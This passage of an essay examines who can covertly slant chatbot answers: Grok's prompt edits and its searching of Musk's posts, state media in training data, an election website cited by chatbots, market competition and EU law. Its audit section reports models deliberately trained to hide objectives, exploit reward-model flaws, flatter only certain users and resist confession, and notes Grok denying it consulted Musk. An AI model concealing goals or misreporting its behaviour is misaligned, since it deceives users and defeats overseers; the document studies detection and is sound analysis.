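The edits were easy to make, but their effects were hard to control. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. An instruction to be "politically incorrect", which doesn't mention specific issues such as abortion or the minimum wage, makes the model more likely to produce whatever tends to accompany that phrase in its training data, including racist abuse.

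Grok's blunders are a poor guide to how precisely a careful owner could steer a system, because the public is least likely to hear about the attempts that work best. The July prompt was vague, and xAI seems to have released it in a hurry. A line telling a chatbot to mention construction costs first whenever someone asks about Measure C would be much easier to follow. A patient company could also test twenty versions of that line on thousands of questions and release the one with the fewest side effects.

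### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

When users asked Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The programmer Simon Willison and others reproduced this. Nobody could have found this behavior by reading the prompt, which told Grok to look for sources representing all sides (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025).

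Willison suggested that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it treated a question about what "you" think as a question about Musk. His explanation is supported by the fact that Grok drew on a range of sources when users asked whom "one" should support. AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts only for certain questions. One was about the New York mayoral election, and its analysis included a warning that a candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok answered no when AFP asked whether it was programmed to consult Musk.

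xAI soon added a line telling Grok to reason independently of Musk's stated beliefs, and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model. The new line was a patch over something the model had acquired in training, perhaps by accident.

Users caught Grok looking up Musk's opinions only because it displayed its searches. If training had given the model those opinions directly, it wouldn't have needed to search for them. Grok's denial wasn't reliable evidence either, since a model's account of its own instructions could be wrong or trained.

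Later incidents were harder to interpret. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* collected answers in which Grok rated Musk a better role model than Jesus, and suggested that someone had reprogrammed the chatbot. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with their questions. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions for several characters, including one meant to convince users that a secret global cabal runs the world. Publishing a chatbot's main prompt evidently doesn't reveal every prompt in use.

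The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. This is further evidence that xAI had weak control over its product, but not that anyone was steering opinion.

### How states influence models

A government can steer a chatbot by regulating the company that makes it. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models' political answers seem consistent with that requirement. Messing (2026) had a language model compare answers about China from nine current models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from that of the training data.

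Governments also influence models they don't regulate, because they produce so much of the text that developers collect. Chinese newspapers print many articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large open training dataset for text matching these articles or the contents of a state-approved news app (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which was 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them.

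Researchers gave Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original version almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less, even when that text came from state-controlled newspapers and covered the same topics.

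The evidence on commercial models is more indirect, since their makers don't disclose what they train on. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in both Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The researchers then extended the test to 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing, a co-author, later found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference in newer models.

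People who write in Chinese might think better of China's government than people who write about it in English, regardless of censorship. The experiment with scripted articles partly addresses this possibility, but nobody can check it by retraining a leading commercial model without state media. Waight and colleagues don't consider any one of their studies decisive. They also think the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments wrote these articles for their citizens, not for language models. On that view, the influence is latent bias rather than steering, at least until some government starts publishing with models in mind.

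Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in web data used for training.

Developers can filter propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with Russian propaganda. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so text collected from the Russian web makes the state's position look like a consensus. This is a good reason, and the paper states it publicly. But a less scrupulous developer could use the same technique to remove one side of a debate about rent control without telling anyone.

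Officials in democracies have also pressured AI companies over their chatbots' answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism had put Donald Trump last. According to The New Republic, his theory was that unflattering answers about the president might be consumer fraud. If a company quietly adjusted its model after such a letter, its users would have no obvious way of knowing.

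### One man's election website

Someone with no inside access to a chatbot can still influence its answers by writing text it draws on. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for the 2026 US midterms and published them on a website called the Ballot Brief, which he hoped both people and chatbots would use. In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) tested whether chatbots did. For The Washington Post, they asked chatbots for a voter guide to an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

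A citation doesn't prove that the site shaped the answer, but The Ballot Brief probably shaped at least one. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. The site also merged two candidates called Robert Garcia into one. These errors look careless rather than partisan. Still, in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) worries about Ezrick's politics because Ezrick used to be chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video site popular with the American right. Ezrick told the Post that he aims for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after seeing the newspaper's findings.

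This complicates the claim that power over beliefs belongs to a few owners. Ezrick reached voters through two of the largest chatbots without having xAI's computers or China's newspapers. But his position was much less secure than an owner's. About a week after the Post told OpenAI what it had found, ChatGPT was citing the Ballot Brief in only 4% of answers. OpenAI said that it acts when people report problems. Part of the drop may have happened because Ballotpedia, an established election site that had been blocking ChatGPT by mistake, lifted the block at around the same time. Anthropic's Claude had relied on nonprofit voter guides in the first test but often cited the Ballot Brief in the second, and Anthropic didn't explain why.

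The errors went well beyond one site. In Schaul and Duncan (2026), *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Companies that fail to stop their chatbots from inventing elections don't have very fine control over the chatbots' answers, although making every answer correct is harder than making some of them lean one way.

### Comparing answers over time

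If a company publishes the prompt it actually uses, anyone can compare an edited version with the previous one. A change made in training leaves no text to compare, so outsiders have to infer it from the system's answers, ideally by asking the same questions before and after the change.

*MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the researchers put 12,000 questions to about a dozen models nearly every day from July to November 2024, during the presidential campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models became less likely to associate Biden with almost every adjective the team tested except "incompetent". They became more likely to associate Harris with "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Trump with "competent" and "trustworthy".

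The researchers didn't claim to know why the shift happened. News coverage had changed, and companies update their models for many reasons, so a shift after an update doesn't prove steering. A record like this is more useful for helping investigators decide which week to ask about.

It would also work better for a broad slant than for a narrow one. Suppose a company's update raised the share of answers favouring one party from 50% to 52%. With 12,000 independent answers a day, that would be about three times the typical random difference between two days, so the researchers would probably notice. If the company instead slanted only its answers about Measure C, and only 20 of the questions were about it, the overall share would change by less than 0.2 percentage points even if all 20 answers flipped. The researchers couldn't distinguish that from random variation. Someone could easily find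 the slant by asking about Measure C a thousand times, but she would have to suspect it first.

A company could also slant answers only for certain users. The MIT team found that models answered differently when told "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", and a chatbot with a memory can hold far more information about its users. A monitor using a blank account would miss these differences.

Outside tests of chatbots are open to dispute because monitors often use an API instead of the website or app that voters use. During the midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the API. The nonprofit said it had compared the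 API with the website and got similar results. A company accused of slanting its answers could raise the same objection, and outsiders would need to test the public product to answer it.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor with better access can look for steering before a system's answers change. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated systems that score models' replies, and not to admit doing so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, much as an ordinary customer can, failed.

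This suggests that access matters a great deal, but one losing team is weak evidence, since its members might have been less skilled or unlucky. The exercise also can't show whether the parameters or the training data helped more.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger successor, *AuditBench*, in February 2026. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. They then trained away most of the models' honesty about these behaviours, so asking directly rarely worked. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

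| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A tool that supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

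In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of inputs for the investigator. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

The tools that examined or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best of these. This is compatible with the 2025 exercise, despite the apparent contradiction, because the winning teams in 2025 could search the training data and none of these investigators could. The best tools also required more control than the public has, since a voter can't make ChatGPT write her next message.

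Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which is much like targeted steering. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When the investigator made the models write users' messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. It did fairly well when they trained models on documents describing the behaviour, but when they used examples of the behaviour itself and the stronger method of training against confession, its average success rate fell to 22.2% and hardly any tool helped. Installing a behaviour this way took 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary ones, which any large developer could easily produce. So training can give an owner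 a much narrower and better hidden slant than xAI got from its prompts.

Real steering might be easier or harder to find than it was in this test. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one might do better. They also note that narrow training like theirs tends to leave clear traces inside a model, whereas a slant spread through a commercial model's whole training might not. Their scoring is also generous, because it ignores up to nine wrong guesses in each run. An auditor who ran the test ten times would have a hundred guesses to sort through.

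### How to test whether covert steering can be caught

All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean one. Suppose 2% of chatbots carried a covert political slant, and an audit caught 60% of those but also flagged 5% of the clean ones. In 1,000 chatbots it would flag 12 slanted ones and 49 clean ones, so about four accusations in five would be false. A company that was steering its users could cite that record to deny an accurate accusation.

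A convincing test would use copies of a current commercial chatbot. An independent body would leave half of them alone and have the company's own engineers slant the rest as subtly as they could. Some of the slanted copies would favour one party on every subject, while others would be slanted only on a single ballot measure or only in answers to tenants. Several teams would examine each copy without knowing whether it was slanted. Some teams would have only the public app, and others would also have the system prompt, older versions of the model, its parameters or its training data.

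If teams with only the public app found most of the slanted copies and rarely flagged the clean ones, journalists and academics could police chatbots largely on their own. If only teams with the training data succeeded, detection would depend on companies opening their records, voluntarily or through mandatory audits. Companies disclose little about how they train commercial models or choose sources, the researcher Rafael Batista points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it monitors its models for political bias, but outsiders can't check that work without the same access.

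Even a reliable audit would mostly show that a slant exists. As with the slant in X's feed, investigators would need internal records to show that anyone intended it or knew about it.

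## Whether competition and choice protect people

Even if nobody can catch a covert slant, the voter can put her question about Measure C to three companies' chatbots, compare the replies and stop using any chatbot that seems unfair. A company that expects this has a commercial reason to answer fairly. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political philosopher Robert S. Taylor argues that republicans have undervalued this kind of protection, and that being able to leave a spouse, an employer or a town can free people from domination.

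The argument that competition protects people holds for chatbots only if four conditions are met. The voter needs alternatives that are good enough to use, and they must not all share the same errors and leanings. She, or somebody she listens to, must be able to notice a slant. She must also be able to switch without much expense or effort.

### How concentrated the markets are

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share range from under 50% to over 80% because analysts count different things. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports figures from the marketing agency Graphite. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) uses browser data from the analytics firm Similarweb, and Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* uses data from Sensor Tower, another analytics firm.

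| Estimate | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, July to September 2026 | Website and mobile app sessions | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Similarweb, September 2026 | Browser visits only | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Apparently monthly users, counted once for each assistant they use | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from phones. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), but only 5.9 billion browser visits. The Sensor Tower figure is low partly because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts towards each, so a share of 46.4% doesn't mean that most chatbot users avoid ChatGPT. Sessions are probably the best of the three measures for judging who could influence the most conversations, though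 a session can be a single question on a trivial subject.

ChatGPT's lead is shrinking on two of these measures. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 65.3% in December 2024, and ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell by 15 percentage points in the year to September 2026. Search has changed much less. Google had 90.01% of the world's search traffic in March 2026 and Bing had 4.98%, according to StatCounter data cited by Search Engine Journal. Google's share has stayed between about 89% and 93% since 2015.

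Search and chatbots are also merging. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries now appear on 80% of Google searches, although Graphite's figure for the United States is 62%. Google also uses its newest Gemini model in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. A voter who checks Gemini's answer on Google may therefore be relying on the same company for both answers, whereas checking ChatGPT's answer there at least involves a rival company.

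### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so these models give users alternatives that no single company controls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

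The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the four-month lag there would be nearly eight months.

Even eight months would hardly matter to someone asking about a rent cap. Open-weight models meet the first condition fairly well on quality, but they reach far fewer people. Few voters will set one up themselves, and those who use one through a website depend on whoever runs the site.

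### The Washington Post's test of six models

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes how The Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers in June 2026. The models had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation switched off. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, and the Post checked that the models' answers were consistent.

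| Model | Left-leaning only | Both | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

All six models gave more left-only than right-only answers. They include a Chinese model and one that Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises as built on conservative principles. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on their output.

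The models differ a great deal in how often they give both sides. On at least 73% of the questions, GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning position while Gemini gave both sides. A voter who switched between the two would notice a difference in their answers.

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced of the six chatbots, but Grok is balanced only on average. It gave a one-sided answer 73% of the time, and its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out. Claude gave one-sided answers less often, but they all leaned left. Someone who asks Grok only about Measure C gets no benefit from it leaning the other way on a different question.

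The test was small. Its percentages are consistent with 30 questions, so 3% would be a single answer. Thirty words also leave little room for two positions, so a model that would normally cover both may have had to pick one. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a left-only answer isn't always biased.

In a larger study, Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeably left-leaning score in late summer 2025, and that Grok's score was the most left-leaning of all.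 Less than a year later, the Post found Grok the most right-leaning of the six models it tested. xAI had released newer versions by then, and the two tests used different methods, so it is hard to say how much Grok itself changed.

### Whether a second chatbot would catch the first one's mistakes

Shared errors are a separate problem from a shared political lean. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

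How much a second opinion helps depends on whether the errors coincide. If each of two chatbots is wrong with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two chatbots are each wrong 36% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 13% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is right 64% of the time, so comparing them is well worth doing. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of about 0.78 between leading models' errors on forecasting questions. At that correlation, both chatbots are wrong 31% of the time, and when the first is wrong, the second is right only 14% of the time.

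Chatbots' errors about election facts may be less correlated than their forecasts, but the published Forum AI results don't show whether they are. Two chatbots can also be wrong in different ways, which would at least alert the voter to a problem. A slant that only one company added would still be easier to catch.

### Whether users can see a slant

Participants in a study by Hall and his colleagues readily called answers slanted, and even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. But the researchers had asked them to look for slant. People using a slanted writing assistant rarely noticed the slant, especially when it matched their own views.

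Reputation is a poor guide to a model's political slant. Someone who chose Grok in summer 2025 because Musk promised an alternative to "woke" AI would have picked the major model that those participants rated most left-leaning.

The voter doesn't have to detect a slant herself if journalists do it for her, as with the Post's test. But such tests mostly cover famous controversies, so they would miss a slant confined to Measure C.

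Competition has a further weakness, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a product gets worse, the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the company loses the people most likely to complain. If a chatbot were slanted, the remaining users would be the ones who didn't notice or didn't mind. The company would lose some income but keep the audience it could most easily influence.

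### What it costs to leave

People do switch chatbots. Claude's monthly users rose from about 60 million to 245 million between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Sensor Tower. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* reports that more people uninstalled ChatGPT around the time of OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense in February. The timing suggests that some users will leave a company over its conduct as well as its product, though it doesn't prove that the deal caused the uninstalls.

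Others keep their first chatbot and add a second. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Having two apps makes comparison easier, but four in five users still had only one.

People sometimes stay with a product without being satisfied with it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this with search engines in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). Making Google users choose a search engine from a list raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. Many people had apparently stayed with Google because they had never properly tried Bing.

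Bing can be useful without much information about a person, whereas an assistant gets better as it learns about its user. Suppose the voter's chatbot has stored her lease, her medical history and two years of conversations about her job. A new one may answer just as well, but she would have to explain all of this again. Switching would be harder still with a personal agent, because she would also have to reconnect her email and calendar and rebuild any tasks she had set up.

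Nobody seems to have measured the effect of memory alone on whether people leave. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that the share of new claude.ai users who were still there six months later rose from 25% to 45%. Memory might explain part of the rise, but so might a better product. More than half of new users still left within six months, so lock-in is far from complete.

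### When competition sorts people or confuses them

Competition gives companies a reason to provide what users want, but users may not want a fair account. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer showed in a 2005 model that if readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, rival newspapers will divide the readers between them, and each will slant further towards its own group. A reader who bought both papers could work out the truth, but most would buy only one.

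Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the slant of American newspapers followed the politics of their readers, while the owner's identity explained little of it. This suggests that the market limited owners' power to dominate readers through slant. The finding is less encouraging about readers' epistemic autonomy, since they were buying papers that favored their own side.

Chatbots have begun to divide in this way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes conservative social media sites splitting the market with new models, although the models perform unevenly. Arya's results show that a company can advertise a political identity but fail to build it.

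Some evidence counts against the fear of sorting. Democrats, Republicans and independents in Hall's study all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Hall also notes that almost 90% of the American urban dailies that covered politics advertised a party connection in 1870, but newspapers came to compete on neutral facts in the twentieth century. However, people may consider an answer unslanted because it agrees with them, and rating one answer in a survey is different from choosing an assistant to talk to every day. Training on users' approval has also taught a small model to agree with whatever its users believed.

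Rivalry can also leave people unsure whom to trust. Companies have an interest in exposing one another's biases, much as Harris hoped that scientists' diverging interests would reassure the public, but they have an equal interest in alleging biases that don't exist. When the Post published its results, Google said that Gemini was designed to be balanced, and Anthropic said it trained Claude to treat viewpoints equally. A voter who hears every company claim fairness and accuse the others of bias may stop believing any of them, or settle on the one she already agrees with.

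### Letting users choose who ranks their feed

Several proposals would spread control more widely than the market has. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by Francis Fukuyama proposed that platforms open their feeds to "middleware", independent services that rank or label posts on a user's behalf. In an argument very close to the republican objection, Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel compared the platforms' power to a loaded gun left on a table, which is dangerous even if nobody nearby wants to fire it.

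With middleware, the voter might have a local newspaper or a tenants' group rank what she sees about Measure C. That service would control the ranking weights, but the platform would still decide which posts it could rank. For a chatbot, a similar service could write the system prompt, choose the sources or check each reply, but it couldn't undo a slant in the model's parameters.

The social network Bluesky already lets anyone build a feed that others can subscribe to. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues showed that an outside ranker can work on X without the platform's help. During the 2024 US campaign, their browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect.

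The experiment also shows the risk, because whoever runs the ranker can move people in either direction. Users could switch rankers more easily than they could leave the platform, but they might choose one that flatters them. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platforms, has asked who would pay for these services and how they could process posts by a user's friends without invading the friends' privacy. Middleware also depends on the platform for access. Block Party, which filtered harassment on Twitter, suspended that service in 2023 after Twitter changed the terms and prices for outside developers.

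### Moving data and connecting systems

Data portability can let people take an assistant's memory of them to a competitor. Since 2018, European law has given people the right to move the data they provided to one company to another. The right doesn't clearly extend to what the company has inferred about them, which may be what makes an assistant feel familiar. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that has a user's old chatbot write out what it remembers, so the user can paste the result into Claude. This is easy to do, but the user has to trust that the old chatbot's account is complete.

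Interoperability lets people on one system communicate with people on another. A European law led WhatsApp to begin exchanging messages with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Interoperability helps most when people stay on a service because their friends use it. It would help less with chatbots, which people mostly use alone, although a common standard for connecting chatbots to email and calendars would make one chatbot easier to replace with another.

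Portable data is also easier to steal or misuse. In the 2010s Facebook let outside apps collect information about users' friends, and data on as many as 87 million people reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An exported chatbot memory could be more revealing than any of that data. Portability still seems worth having, since it directly makes it easier to switch services and the user can decide whether to take the risk.

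### Public and open-weight models

A publicly run model could open the deepest layers to inspection. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its parameters, training data and methods. Outsiders can look for state propaganda in its training data, which they can't do with GPT-5.5. But Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models when it came out, and publishing a model doesn't ensure that people will use it.

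A public chatbot would give this power to the state, or to whatever public body ran the service. Public broadcasting has worked well in some countries and badly in others. In 2016 Poland's governing party gave a minister the power to appoint the heads of public television, and the broadcaster then promoted that government for years. A public chatbot would need an independent board and secure funding to be safer than a private one. Even then, it would work better as one option among several than as a replacement for the others.

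Publishing a model's parameters lets outsiders retrain it. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 topics that China's government censors, and published its version. No user of a closed model could have done this. Perplexity had to decide which topics to include and what made a good answer, so its users relied on its judgement instead of DeepSeek's, although they could compare the two versions.

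The same freedom lets people remove safeguards, add a hidden loyalty or train a small model to persuade, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Open weights therefore reduce the power of a few large owners but give some of that power to many people whom nobody monitors. This tradeoff is better for political influence than for weapons, because someone with a slanted copy still has to find an audience.

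### Antitrust action

Antitrust law can open the interface defaults and the search index to competitors. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He didn't make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying to be the default. Both sides appealed.

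The Bing experiment suggests that sharing data and ending exclusive deals will achieve little unless people also try the alternatives. Breaking up a company would create more owners but wouldn't make their models' errors more independent, since the successors would probably train on much the same text. Sharing search data also gives more companies access to people's queries.

Antitrust also gives officials leverage over companies that shape public opinion. In July 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which reviews some media mergers, approved the takeover of CBS's parent company after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias. A government that could block an AI company's merger, or threaten to break the company up, could ask it for similar promises about its chatbot's answers.

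## Laws, audits, company commitments and warnings

Competition lets users leave, but each company keeps its power over those who stay. More direct safeguards can limit that power, limit how the company uses it, or help users resist it. On the republican view, the first two kinds of safeguard overlap. In Hamilton's formula, a company dominates its users to the extent that it can interfere with them at will and with impunity. A law that reliably exposed and punished secret steering would therefore reduce the company's power, even if its engineers could still edit the system prompt.

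### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four tests, and a case must meet all four for the ban to apply.

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
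3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban originally proposed covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. According to the guidelines, it can cover a system that learns to manipulate people from its training data or from user feedback, as the small model that Williams and colleagues trained did. It can also cover a model that detects when someone is testing it and behaves well only then.

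Suppose a European city votes on Measure C, and a secret prompt makes a chatbot leave out the measure's exemption for new buildings. This meets the first test and probably the second, since the reply misleads people. The third is harder to meet, but a regulator would only need to show that the omission was likely to change an average voter's decision.

The case would probably fail the fourth test. The guidelines explain significant harm mainly as physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, and add that the effect on individuals must always be material. A voter who was misled about a rent cap has hardly suffered such harm, because her vote almost certainly didn't decide the result. A regulator could reply that the number of people affected also counts, and that tenants as a group lose a lot of money if the measure fails. That would be an ambitious argument, since the bans carry the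 act's highest fines and the European Commission therefore wants authorities to interpret them narrowly. The law has the same difficulty as Benn and Lazar's account of influence, in which a slant can decide a vote without doing much to any one voter.

The guidelines mostly exempt accidental errors if the company has warned users and taken precautions. The exception is systems that companies intend for sensitive uses such as elections, where companies are expected to take more care.

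European consumer law doesn't require significant harm, and courts have held that even accurate information can mislead. The law would fit the case of the shopping chatbot that argued for sponsored products. But it only protects people's decisions as consumers, so it wouldn't help someone whose chatbot misled her about a vote.

Anyone can complain to a national regulator about a breach of Article 5, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts may interpret the tests differently. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a). The article limits only harmful uses of the power to steer people, so a company doesn't breach it merely by being able to slant every answer.

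Texas has had a much narrower ban since January 2026. It applies only to AI systems that someone intentionally designs or uses to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

Another part of the AI Act is better suited to political slant. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 lists harmful manipulation among them. The code's description includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, so a case wouldn't depend on harm to an individual voter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The Commission couldn't fine companies under these rules until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge them by. The code also leaves the first assessment to the developer, which is a weakness if the developer is responsible for the manipulation.

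### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, regulates online platforms and search engines in the EU and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users there. Four of its articles matter most for recommender systems, the software that ranks a feed.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them, according to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. The law firm Freshfields points out that this duty doesn't apply to search engines, and that platforms needn't list every parameter or disclose their weights. Twitter could have complied by telling users that replies mattered more than likes, without mentioning that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

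Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. This lets people avoid a personalised feed, but the alternative could still be slanted, because a service can boost one account for all its users without profiling them. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), a republican critique of feed algorithms, mentions reports that Elon Musk had X's engineers boost his posts after Joe Biden's got far more engagement.

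The option may also come too late for people who have used a personalised feed for years. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on people's political opinions, partly because they kept following the accounts it had shown them.

Companies have little reason to make a feed without profiling convenient to use. In a 2014 experiment, Facebook let some users turn its algorithm off, and they spent less time on the site, according to *Flood the Zone with Shit*. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching Dutch users back after they had chosen it.

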